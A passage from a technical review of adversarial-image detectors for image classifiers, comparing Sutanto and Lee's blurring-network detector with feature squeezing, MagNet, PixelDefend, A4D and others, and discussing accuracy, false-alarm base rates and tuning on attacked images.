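The comparison includes four earlier detectors. Three look for statistical differences between clean and attacked pictures: an "artifact" detector, one based on Gaussian process regression, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses a picture's distances from its neighbours. The fourth, Liang and colleagues' adaptive noise reduction, smooths a picture and checks whether its label changes.

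The only measure is accuracy, the share of all pictures that a detector judges correctly. The table gives the blurring-network detector's accuracy against each attack at increasing strengths.

| Pictures | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.7%, 61.3%, 56.1%, 51.4% | 78.9%, 52.9%, 50.4%, 49.1% | 70.6%, 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1%, 80.5%, 80.2%, 80.0% | 79.7%, 80.1%, 80.1%, 79.4% | 79.3%, 87.1% |
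| Dogs and cats | 85.2%, 88.5%, 89.1%, 91.0% | 91.6%, 90.1% | 91.7%, 95.9% |
| ImageNet | 80.1%, 83.8%, 84.0%, 86.2% | 88.3%, 88.1% | 92.4%, 96.5% |

On MNIST, the noise budgets for FGSM and BIM run from 0.1 to 0.4, where 1 is the full range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, they are 1, 3, 6 and 9 brightness levels out of 255. On the photographs, they are apparently 1, 2, 4 and 6 levels for FGSM, and 10 and 20 for BIM. The two CW settings are meant to produce a barely wrong answer and a more confident wrong answer.

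When half the pictures are clean, accuracy A depends on the detection rate D and the false positive rate F:

$$A = \frac{D + (1-F)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D - F = 2A - 1$$

At 50% accuracy, the detector flags clean and attacked pictures equally often. Against the strongest BIM noise on MNIST, it flagged attacked digits about 2 percentage points less often than clean ones.

CIFAR-10 accuracy stays near 80% at almost every strength. One possible reason is that Sutanto and Lee resized these pictures to fit the network they built for the dog and cat photographs. If they enlarged each picture from 32 pixels across to 224, every original pixel became about seven pixels wide. A 5×5-pixel blur would then cover less than one original pixel, so it would remove little of the noise.

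### Why stronger noise is easier to detect on photographs

On both sets of photographs, the detector's accuracy rose as FGSM noise got stronger, while the accuracy of adaptive noise reduction tended to fall. On ImageNet, adaptive noise reduction fell from 86.4% at one brightness level to 50.3% at six. On dogs and cats the fall was uneven, with scores of 91.3%, 67.6%, 82.6% and 57.3%. Liang and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own ImageNet tests, where the detection rate fell from 89.6% to 78.9% when the noise rose from one level to two.

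The difference arises because adaptive noise reduction catches an attack only if cleaning the image changes its label, whereas the blurring-network detector needs only a change in the classifier's responses.

Suppose the true class has a response of 8 and the attacker's class has a response of 6. Each level of noise adds 1 to the attacker's class, and the cleaned copy keeps 30% of the noise. Four levels of noise raise the attacker's class to 10, so the image gets the wrong label. In the cleaned copy that response is only 7.2, so the true label returns and a check for changed labels detects the attack. Eight levels raise the attacker's class to 14, and its response in the copy is still 8.4, so the label stays wrong and the check misses the attack. But the response has dropped by 40%, compared with 28% for the weaker noise, so the similarity score is lower and the image looks more suspicious.

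The CW results fit this account. CW attacks that produced more confident wrong answers were easier for the blurring-network detector to catch on both sets of photographs, while the score for adaptive noise reduction fell by about 8 points.

Some of the rise may occur because weak attacks often fail. In Liang and colleagues' tests, FGSM at one brightness level failed to change GoogLeNet's label for about 22% of the ImageNet pictures, and at two levels for about 10%. Sutanto and Lee don't say whether they removed such pictures from their tests. A failed attack probably changes the responses less, which makes it harder to detect, although missing it does little harm. CW adds as little noise as possible but rarely fails, and the detector's accuracy against it on photographs was at least 91.7%, well above its accuracy against one-level FGSM. Faint noise alone therefore can't explain the low accuracy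 against weak FGSM.

However, doubling the BIM budget from 10 to 20 levels lowered accuracy slightly on both sets of photographs. Sutanto and Lee attribute this to the network reproducing part of the very strong noise.

### Why the detector fails on digits

The same problem was much worse on MNIST, where the detector's accuracy against FGSM dropped from 85.7% to 51.4% as the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.4. All four rival detectors scored at least 70% against the largest budgets of both FGSM and BIM.

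A budget of 0.4 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 102 brightness levels out of 255. Attacks on MNIST digits need such strong noise because its effect grows with the number of pixel values, as in the earlier weighted sum, and a digit has only 784. In an example from Liang and colleagues, fooling a classifier on a digit took noise at least 50 times stronger than on a colour picture.

Sutanto and Lee attribute the failure to how easily the deep image prior reproduces large black-and-white noise. As a rough calculation, suppose a digit consists of 100 white pixels on a black background, so its squared brightness values add up to 100. By the same measure, noise of 0.4 on all 784 pixels adds up to 784 × 0.16, or about 125. Pixels can't go below black or above white, which removes about half of that, but the noise is still a large part of what the network must reproduce. In a photograph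 of medium brightness, by contrast, noise of six levels amounts to only about 0.2% of the picture's squared brightness.

The simplified formula for the deep image prior doesn't predict this failure, because in it the network restores the same share of the noise whether the noise is strong or weak. The likely cause is the optimiser, Adam, which takes steps of roughly the same size however large the error is. The direction of those steps depends on where most of the error lies. Most of the error in a photograph is missing detail, so the steps mainly restore detail, but when a digit is very noisy, much of the error is missing noise, and the steps restore that too. The detector also takes ten steps on digits and only two on photographs. This explanation is untested, since Sutanto and Lee didn't measure how much noise the copies contained.

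The paper treats the MNIST results as less important because such black-and-white pictures are uncommon in real life. That is reasonable for a system that looks at photographs, but less so for one that reads scanned forms. A person would notice noise this strong, but an automatic system may run without anyone checking the images. The failure also shows that a detector that catches weak noise won't necessarily catch strong noise, even though strong noise stands out more. Testing this detector on digits only with FGSM at 0.1 would not have revealed that it stops working at 0.3.

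### Checking the paper's claims

In Sutanto and Lee's results, their detector came first in 19 of the 36 combinations of dataset, attack and attack strength. This contradicts their conclusion that it outperforms the other detectors on all the datasets.

| Pictures | Settings tested | Settings where the detector came first |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 |
| Dogs and cats | 8 | 6 |
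| ImageNet | 8 | 7 |

On CIFAR-10, the blurring-network detector beat every rival with a score against FGSM but lost to some of them against other attacks. LID scored 86.5% against the strongest BIM noise, compared with the detector's 79.4%. The Gaussian process detector scored 94.9% against the more confident CW attack, compared with 87.1%. Adaptive noise reduction, the best rival on most MNIST settings, has no CIFAR-10 scores because Sutanto and Lee had no code for it on that dataset.

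The blurring network's wins on photographs are all against adaptive noise reduction. Sutanto and Lee list the other three detectors as "not working" on photographs and give no scores for them. They attribute this to weaker noise in photographs, which makes the statistical differences between clean and attacked pictures too small to use. The lead over adaptive noise reduction is still often large, reaching 36 points for the strongest FGSM noise on ImageNet.

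Detection took 0.039 seconds per picture for MNIST and 0.048 for CIFAR-10, which both contain small pictures, but 0.114 for dog and cat photographs and 0.121 for ImageNet photographs. The paper reports a time of less than 0.05 seconds for real photographs too, but its measurements support that only for the small pictures. An RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor can therefore check about eight photographs a second, which may be enough for uploaded pictures but not for every frame of a video.

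Starting from the blurring network made reconstruction more than 35 times faster than using an ordinary deep image prior, which took 4.35 seconds for a dog or cat photograph and 4.43 seconds for an ImageNet photograph.

### How attacked pictures entered the tuning

The blurring network trains only on clean pictures, but Sutanto and Lee used attacked pictures to set up the rest of the detector. They chose the thresholds and the number of fitting steps by hand, after many experiments, to get the highest accuracy, which can't be measured without attacked pictures. They don't mention keeping a separate set of pictures for these experiments.

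In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list tuning thresholds on test data as one of ten common pitfalls. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in each, so Sutanto and Lee are not unusual. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

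The tuning probably didn't inflate the scores much, because Sutanto and Lee chose only two thresholds and two step counts, and four numbers can't fit the peculiarities of thousands of pictures. The bigger problem is that FGSM, BIM and CW were no longer unknown attacks if they helped to set the thresholds. Liang and colleagues tuned their detector more carefully, using FGSM alone at one strength for each dataset, and checked the settings on separate pictures. They then tested it on new pictures and on two attacks that had played no part in the design, DeepFool and CW. The blurring-network detector could be tested in a similar way by setting its threshold from clean pictures, or from one attack, before trying the others.

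The results are more informative about noise strength, because the threshold stayed the same at every noise level. The same threshold worked on photographs with noise budgets from 1 to 20 brightness levels, which is good evidence that the detector can handle new strengths within that range. The MNIST results show that it can't handle every strength.

All three attacks spread faint noise over the whole picture. Sutanto and Lee nevertheless write that the detector works regardless of the type of attack, since its training needs no adversarial pictures. This doesn't follow, because an attack could leave the classifier's responses to the picture and its copy nearly the same. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector, also compares the classifier's responses before and after simplifying a picture. Sutanto and Lee note that it does worse against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot, than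 against L2 attacks. They didn't test their own detector on L0 attacks, stickers or warps, and they left detector-aware attacks to future research.

### How many alarms would be real

Accuracy gives only an upper limit on how often the detector flags clean pictures. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula above gives F ≤ 2 − 2A. Each dataset had one threshold for all attacks, and presumably one set of clean pictures, so the highest accuracy on a dataset gives the tightest limit.

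On the dog and cat photographs, the highest accuracy was 95.87%, so the false positive rate was at most 8.3%. By the same calculation, it was at most 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.7% on MNIST. These limits also mean the detector missed at least 21% of the dog and cat photographs with the weakest FGSM noise, though some of those attacks may have failed to fool the classifier.

As an earlier example showed, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even with a false positive rate of 5%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to programs that watch for computer break-ins. If a share π of the incoming pictures is adversarial, the same formula gives the share of alarms that are real:

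$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Consider a detector that catches 90% of adversarial pictures and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On a test with equal numbers of each it scores 90%, about the same as the blurring-network detector on dogs and cats. If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.009$$

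so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to about 1%, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson likewise concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. In his example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be real.

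A test with 500 clean photographs is too small to establish a very low false positive rate. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, if the detector caught 90% of adversarial pictures and one picture in 1,000 was adversarial, about 87% of its alarms would be false.

Sutanto and Lee's thresholds are also unsuitable for rare attacks, because maximising accuracy on a test where half the images are clean gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack. A defender who expects few attacks should accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The published results cover only one threshold per dataset, so they don't show how many attacks the detector would still catch after that change. A higher false positive rate would be acceptable if each alarm merely triggered a slower automatic check, but even 1% could be too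 high if each alarm meant rejecting the picture or calling a person.

### Replications and later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the detector's results. Ding and colleagues, who published their noise-removal method the following year, cite Sutanto and Lee's earlier experiment with cat photographs, but that experiment didn't involve detection.

Replicating the results would take some guesswork, because Sutanto and Lee leave out settings such as the strength of the blur and don't name the classifier they attacked in the photograph tests. Each of these choices affects the scores, so a threshold of 74 or 98 might not work for someone who chose differently.

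## Benchmark tests of other detectors trained on clean images

Sutanto and Lee tuned their detector with attacked pictures, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a detector can do with only clean ones. Several other detectors come closer to using only clean pictures, and they follow two designs. One compares the classifier's responses to a picture and to a simplified or cleaned copy, as the blurring-network detector does. The other measures how unusual a picture is among clean ones, usually without involving the classifier. The two designs have nearly opposite weaknesses, so the choice of attacks in a benchmark can determine which one looks better.

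### Setting a threshold from clean images

Any detector with a score can get its threshold from clean pictures. The defender chooses an acceptable false positive rate, scores a set of clean pictures, and takes the lowest threshold that keeps the share of flagged pictures within that rate. In *MDD* (2025), which applies the comparison design to voice recordings, the rule is essentially

$$\tau = \min\left\{t : \frac{|\{x \in T : d(x) > t\}|}{|T|} \le F_{\text{target}}\right\}$$

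where T is the set of clean recordings, d(x) is the score and F_target is the chosen rate.

Suppose the defender scores n clean pictures and uses the k-th highest score as the threshold. A new clean picture from the same source is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability k/(n + 1). With 200 clean pictures and k = 2, that is about 1%. This rate is an average over all the sets of 200 that the defender might have drawn, and for a particular set the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. A false positive rate of 0.1%, which would make about half the alarms real in the earlier example, requires at least 999 clean pictures.

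Xu, Evans and Qi (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017) aimed to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean images. On new clean images, their detector wrongly flagged 3.98% from MNIST, 4.93% from CIFAR-10 and 8.33% from ImageNet. They had only about 450 clean images for setting the ImageNet threshold, so chance probably explains part of the excess over 5%.

The rule only controls false alarms. A detector whose score is unaffected by attacks can still meet a 5% false-alarm target, but it will catch only about 5% of attacks.

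### Squeezing out the noise

Feature squeezing makes copies of a picture with less detail and checks how far the classifier's answer moves. One squeezer rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels. Another, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a third averages similar patches from a wider area. None of them needs training. If g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes and q_j is the j-th squeezer, the score is

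$$S(x) = \max_j \|g(x) - g(q_j(x))\|_1$$

The difference between the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing is 0 if they are identical and 2 if the classifier assigns all its probability to one class before squeezing and to another afterwards. Xu and colleagues take the largest difference across squeezers because they expect different squeezers to suit different kinds of noise.

Squeezing works well on digits, where the blurring network failed against strong noise. Rounding every pixel to black or white erases noise of 0.3 from any pixel that began below 0.2 or above 0.8, and most pixels in a digit are close to black or white. Rounding can't undo an attack that turns a few black pixels white, but a median filter removes isolated pixels.

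The table gives the share of successful attacks that the combined detector caught. Each figure comes from a few dozen pictures. For attacks that aim at a chosen label, the table shows the version aimed at the next class in the list.

| Attack | Noise measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | L∞ | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| CW | L∞ | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
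| DeepFool | L2 | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW | L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| CW | L0 | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| JSMA | L0 | 100% | 83.7% | not tested |

On colour pictures, the detector catches nearly every CW attack but misses most FGSM attacks, although FGSM is the oldest and simplest of the seven. The overall AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.957, doesn't reflect these misses because eight of the eleven attacks it covers are versions of CW or JSMA.

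Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection because their noise is larger, but their measurements suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. On ImageNet, the L∞ version of CW aimed at the least likely class altered images more than BIM did, in both largest single change and Euclidean length, yet the detector caught all of its images. How far the noise pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer may matter more. BIM raises the classifier's loss as far as its budget allows, so the classifier can stay wrong even after some of the noise is removed. CW penalizes extra noise and has little reason to exceed the confidence the attacker asked for.

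The detector also misses some attacks because its threshold on CIFAR-10 is high. Squeezing disturbs clean pictures so much that keeping false alarms near 5% required a threshold of 1.14. Suppose an attacked picture gets a probability of 0.55 for the wrong class and 0.45 for the right one, and squeezing restores complete certainty in the right class. The score is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts the picture even though squeezing undid the attack. The detector will miss FGSM pictures this way more often than CW pictures, because FGSM's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 have an average confidence of 85%, compared with 98% for CW's.

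### Adjusting the squeeze to the picture

Adaptive noise reduction, the blurring network's only rival on photographs, chooses how strongly to simplify each picture from its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of pixels at brightness level i. A picture that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. Liang and colleagues round pictures below 4 bits to two levels, those between 4 and 5 bits to four, and busier ones to six. They also smooth the busiest pictures, except at pixels where rounding alone stays closer to the original value. Simple pictures get the harshest treatment because an attack on a digit needs strong noise.

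The detector flags any picture whose label changes. It gives no score, so a defender can trade missed attacks for fewer false alarms only by changing the filter. In the test with the weakest FGSM noise on ImageNet, it wrongly flagged 88 of at most 1,489 clean photographs, a rate of at least 5.9%. In a CW test on digits, the rate was only 0.9%.

The detector caught 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial images, and 97.8% of the images it flagged were adversarial. If only one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the second figure would fall to about 4%.

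The results for DeepFool and CW are the most useful, because Liang and colleagues tuned their settings only on FGSM. The detector caught 94.5% of the DeepFool images aimed at GoogLeNet, 96.9% of those aimed at another classifier, CaffeNet, and 98.9% of the basic CW attacks on digits. This is good evidence that the method works on new attack algorithms that add faint noise. It is weaker evidence that the method works at new noise strengths, because the detector did worse when Liang and colleagues doubled FGSM's noise on photographs.

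### MagNet and the autoencoder

The closest ancestor of the blurring-network detector is MagNet. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, train autoencoders to reproduce clean pictures, sometimes with a little random noise added to the input. An autoencoder should reproduce pictures like those in its training well and others badly, so one of their scores is the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p$$

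where ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy, and p is 1 or 2. This score measures how unusual the picture is and doesn't involve the classifier.

It misses attacks with small noise, so Meng and Chen add a score that compares the classifier's answers to the picture and the copy. If P and Q are the two lists of class probabilities and M is their average, this score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q, M)$$

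where KL(P, M) = Σ P_i ln(P_i/M_i) measures how far P departs from M. When the classifier is almost certain of both answers, P and Q are nearly the same and the score is close to zero. Meng and Chen therefore divide the classifier's raw class scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before computing the probabilities, which makes the remaining differences visible.

They set each threshold using 5,000 clean validation pictures. They say they choose the highest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit, but any higher threshold would too, so they must mean the lowest. On CIFAR-10, they use three scores with false positive limits of 0.5%, 1% and 1%. They reject a picture if any score exceeds its threshold, so the combined false positive rate could reach 2.5%.

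MagNet's published success rates exceed 99% against nine of ten attacks on MNIST and range from 76.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10. These rates measure the whole defence rather than detection alone. MagNet also passes accepted pictures through an autoencoder to clean them, and Meng and Chen count a success whenever MagNet rejects an attacked picture or the classifier labels it correctly. At their weakest FGSM setting on MNIST, the classifier was 96.8% accurate with no defence, so MagNet had to reject or correct only the remaining 3.2% of pictures to reach the 100% they report.

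Xu and colleagues measured the detection rates separately. They configured MagNet's detectors as the MagNet paper describes, then adjusted feature squeezing so that its false positive rates matched MagNet's.

| Pictures | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, MagNet's detectors missed half of the successful attacks. The comparison also shows how much feature squeezing depends on allowing many false alarms. At its original thresholds, it had caught 98.2% of attacks on MNIST and 84.5% on CIFAR-10.

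Meng and Chen conjectured that their results would generalise to other attacks because they hadn't trained MagNet on any. EAD, an attack they hadn't tried, soon provided a check. It keeps the sum of all the changes (the L1 norm) small. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites work that found MagNet less effective against EAD, even when the attacker didn't know that MagNet was there. EAD still fools a classifier with small changes spread over the picture, so MagNet had trouble with a new algorithm well before anyone tried a new family of attacks, such as stickers.

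### Comparing two networks

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) report much higher and more even detection rates in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*. Their detector runs the original picture through one version of the classifier and a JPEG2000-compressed copy through another, which they trained further on compressed pictures. Compression removes some adversarial noise, so the two outputs should differ more for an attacked picture than for a clean one.

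The detector doesn't compare their answers directly. Before deployment, it uses clean pictures to build a statistical profile of each class from the activity in each network's second-to-last layer. When a picture arrives, the detector adds different random noise to it to make a batch of variants, runs the batch through both networks, and computes how far the batch departs from every class profile. This gives one list of distances for the ordinary network, V_R, and one for the compressed network, V_C. The score is the distance between the lists:

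$$P_A = \|V_R - V_C\|_2$$

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas tried seven attacks: FGSM, PGD, Square, DeepFool, CW, JSMA and Elastic Net (EAD). Detection rates were between 97.0% and 100% on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and a set of small ImageNet pictures from 50 classes. No clean test pictures caused false alarms.

They guaranteed zero false alarms on the clean test pictures by setting the threshold above the score of every one. Still, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of these pictures, so by the ranking argument the true false positive rate is probably below 0.03% if new pictures resemble them. If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, that rate and a detection rate of 97.8%, the lowest on CIFAR-10, would make at least three quarters of the alarms real, a far higher share than for any other detector in this section.

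There are reasons to wait for a replication. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was still 62.7% accurate on the FGSM pictures, so most of them hadn't fooled it, but the detector flagged every one. Feature squeezing, which looks for a change in the classifier's answer, caught only 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10, as expected. A score that separates 10,000 clean pictures from 10,000 mostly unsuccessful attacks without error must be responding to something other than the wrong label. It could be extremely sensitive to any added noise, or the clean and attacked pictures could have been prepared differently. Testing the detector on pictures with harmless random noise would help to tell these explanations apart.

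The comparison with other detectors is also shaky. It uses results from earlier papers, which had different classifiers, attack strengths and false positive rates. It lists feature squeezing as detecting 99.6% of FGSM attacks on ImageNet, but Xu and colleagues reported 43.4%.

### Measuring how unusual a picture is

A detector can also ignore the classifier's answer and ask whether the picture looks like a typical clean one. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use PixelCNN, an image generator that they train only on clean pictures. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it, row by row, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole picture:

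$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

To turn this into a verdict, Song and colleagues rank the new picture among the N training pictures. If T of those are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

$$\frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so a picture that is at least as probable as only 499 of them has a p-value of 1%. By the same ranking argument as before, rejecting every picture with a p-value of 1% or less should give a false positive rate of about 1%. This assumes that new clean pictures rank like the training pictures, which would fail if PixelCNN had memorised its training set. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test pictures were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as expected under this assumption.

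At a noise budget of 8 levels, the test worked best on FGSM and BIM and less well on DeepFool and CW. Song and colleagues present these results as curves without AUROC figures, but the order is the reverse of feature squeezing's. Feature squeezing works best on faint noise because it has to remove the attack's effect. A probability test has to detect the noise itself, which is harder when the noise is faint.

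The test also flags harmless pictures. Random noise of up to 8 levels per pixel made pictures look improbable too, although the classifier still labelled 87% of them correctly. A grainy photograph from a cheap camera could therefore be flagged.

With PixelCNN, Song and colleagues also found it easy to detect changes that make a picture less probable but hard to detect changes that make it more probable. When they used PixelCNN to clean attacked pictures by nudging them towards higher probability, the DeepFool and CW pictures became barely distinguishable from clean ones. The classifier labelled about 80% of these cleaned pictures correctly, so most were no longer dangerous. But an attack that produced probable-looking pictures from the start would be a problem for this detector. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) describes two newer attacks that work somewhat like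 this, M3D and Diff-PGD, as a new challenge for detectors. Both use image generators to make more natural adversarial images.

Better generators offer other ways to measure unusualness. The Expected Perturbation Score, which Zhang and others proposed in 2023, uses a diffusion model.

Another option is to judge many pictures at once. *USAD* (2026) describes tests that compare a set of incoming pictures with a set of clean ones, usually with the maximum mean discrepancy:

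$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2$$

where μ_P and μ_Q are the average features of the two sets. Averaging makes small but consistent shifts visible. If an attack moves a feature by 0.3 standard deviations, one picture reveals almost nothing, but the average of 100 attacked pictures moves by three times its own standard error. If only one of the 100 is adversarial, however, the average hardly moves. These tests control how often a whole clean set raises an alarm, and an alarm doesn't identify the bad pictures. They suit a defender who expects a flood of attacks better than one who expects an occasional adversarial picture.

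### Ten captions and seven attacks

Krakover and colleagues need no generator of their own, because their detector, A4D, relies on CLIP. For each incoming picture, A4D computes the similarity u_j to each of its ten captions about noise and tampering. It standardises these values with the means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j from 200 clean pictures and adds them up:

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

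The weights v_j come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of similarities that varies most among the clean pictures. Scoring a picture takes about 0.009 seconds.

Before settling on captions, Krakover and colleagues tried a simpler score, the distance between an image's position in CLIP's feature space and the point that images move towards as an attack gets stronger. The next table gives AUROC on Tiny ImageNet for this baseline, for A4D with four target classifiers, and for an ordinary wavelet-based noise estimator. The budget is 8/255 for every attack except CW and DeepFool, which search for noise with a small L2 norm.

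| Detector and classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Square | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance baseline | 0.939 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.854 | 0.663 | 0.668 |
| A4D, Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| A4D, ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| A4D, DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
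| A4D, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 |
| Wavelets, Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.829 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.501 |

The baseline is close to useful on FGSM and not much better than guessing on CW. The captions raise nearly every score, but a large gap between attacks remains with all four classifiers. Krakover and colleagues attribute this gap to the shape of the noise. CW and DeepFool concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, while the noise from the other attacks looks more like the random noise that CLIP is sensitive to.

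In practice, the gap between the detectors is larger than the gap in their AUROCs. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 5%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.996 catches about 98% of attacks, one with 0.78 catches about 29%, and one with 0.628 catches about 12%. These conversions are rough because Krakover and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed threshold.

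The wavelet detector, which only estimates how noisy a picture is and uses no classifier or captions, equals A4D on FGSM and comes within about two points of it on PGD and AutoAttack. These attacks are therefore easy to detect at 8/255, and a high score on them is weak evidence for any particular method. A4D's main advantage is on CW, DeepFool and Square, where the wavelet detector does much worse.

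A4D's average for Wide-ResNet is 0.925 across the seven attacks. It averages 0.984 on the five attacks with the 8/255 budget and 0.778 on the other two, so its overall average would have been much lower on a benchmark with more attacks like CW. Feature squeezing's average would have been higher. A defender could run both detectors and split the permitted false alarms between them, since one may catch images that the other misses. Together they would detect faint noise better than either does alone, but each would need a stricter threshold.

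### Where attacked images influenced the settings

All of these detectors can be trained without attacked pictures, but most of their builders looked at some before fixing the design.

| Detector | Where the threshold comes from | Settings that attacked images influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Clean pictures, 5% target | The combination of squeezers |
| Adaptive noise reduction | No threshold, any changed label counts | Brightness levels, entropy limits and smoothing filter |
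| MagNet | Clean pictures, 0.1% to 1% per score | Unclear |
| Compressed pair | Above every clean test picture | Possibly the threshold |
| PixelDefend's p-value | A chosen p-value | None reported |
| A4D | None published | The captions and how to combine them |

Xu and colleagues set every threshold for feature squeezing from clean pictures, but they picked the combination of squeezers that caught the most attacks in their test. Clean pictures alone would have been enough to rule out the worst choices. Rounding CIFAR-10 colours to a single bit, for example, disturbs clean pictures so badly that the threshold has to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2. But someone without attacked pictures would have had good reason to prefer the gentlest squeezer on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which has a threshold of 0.28 and catches 48% of attacks. A small median filter needs a threshold of 1.13 and catches 84%.

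A4D has a similar dependence. Clean pictures can show the direction in which caption similarities vary most, but not whether attacks will move a picture in that direction. Krakover and colleagues chose this way of combining the captions because it gave the best average AUROC on a validation set that included attacked pictures. It scored 0.925, compared with 0.915 for taking the maximum and 0.836 for the minimum. They also chose the captions by hand, based on their validation results.

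The validation scores are identical to the published test scores for DeiT-Small on all seven attacks, so that row of the table can't count as an independent test. The other three classifiers give better evidence because the same attack leaves different noise when it targets a different classifier. However, the seven attack algorithms were apparently the same for all four classifiers.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas write that the threshold for the compressed pair should clear all the clean samples "and still give good results on the adversarial data". This wording leaves open how much the attacked images influenced the threshold. If the clean images alone determined it, apart from the margin added on CIFAR-10, the attacked images had little influence. For MagNet, Meng and Chen show that low temperatures suit low-confidence CW attacks and high temperatures suit high-confidence ones. They use one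 low and one high temperature but don't explain how they chose the values.

PixelDefend's p-value is the most strictly attack-agnostic, because it has no setting that an attack could have influenced. Song and colleagues also describe a variant of their cleaning method that skips pictures with a high enough probability. They set its cut-off with possible attacks in mind and concede that it is "no longer attack-agnostic". Others use the term less strictly, and papers disagree about which methods it covers. Song and colleagues call feature squeezing attack-agnostic, while Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas list it among the attack-specific methods.

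Adaptive noise reduction is openly tuned on attacks, but its results on DeepFool and CW are still some of the best evidence about detecting unknown attacks. For feature squeezing and A4D, every attack in the results may have influenced the detector's design.

All six detectors were tested on a narrow range of attack families. Feature squeezing, MagNet and the compressed pair were tested on attacks that change only a few pixels, and feature squeezing caught at least 83.7% of these. But Xu and colleagues already knew that a median filter is good at removing isolated pixels, so this family was not new to them. None of the six was tested on a sticker or a warp. A median filter a few pixels wide would leave a large sticker almost intact, so the classifier would probably give the same wrong answer before and after squeezing.

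## Tests that train on one attack and try another

The builders of most clean-trained detectors looked at attacked pictures before they settled the design, so it is hard to tell which attacks were unknown to them. This is clearer in a transfer test, where the builders train a detector on clean pictures and pictures from one attack, then test it on another attack without retraining. Repeating this for every pair of attacks gives a grid with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack.

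Let G_AB be the score of a detector trained on attack A and tested on attack B. The cost of not knowing B in advance is then

$$G_{BB} - G_{AB}$$

Both scores are for the same test attack because some attacks are easier to detect than others, whatever the detector was trained on. A small drop in score can mean that the detector generalises well, or only that A and B are nearly the same attack. Many published grids consist mostly of closely related attacks.

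### Close variants of the training attack

In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt CLIP to separate clean faces from attacked ones. They add a small trainable layer to its image side and trainable words to its captions. They call this anomaly detection, although the training uses attacked faces. Their cross-attack tests cover eight attacks with a noise budget of 5/255.

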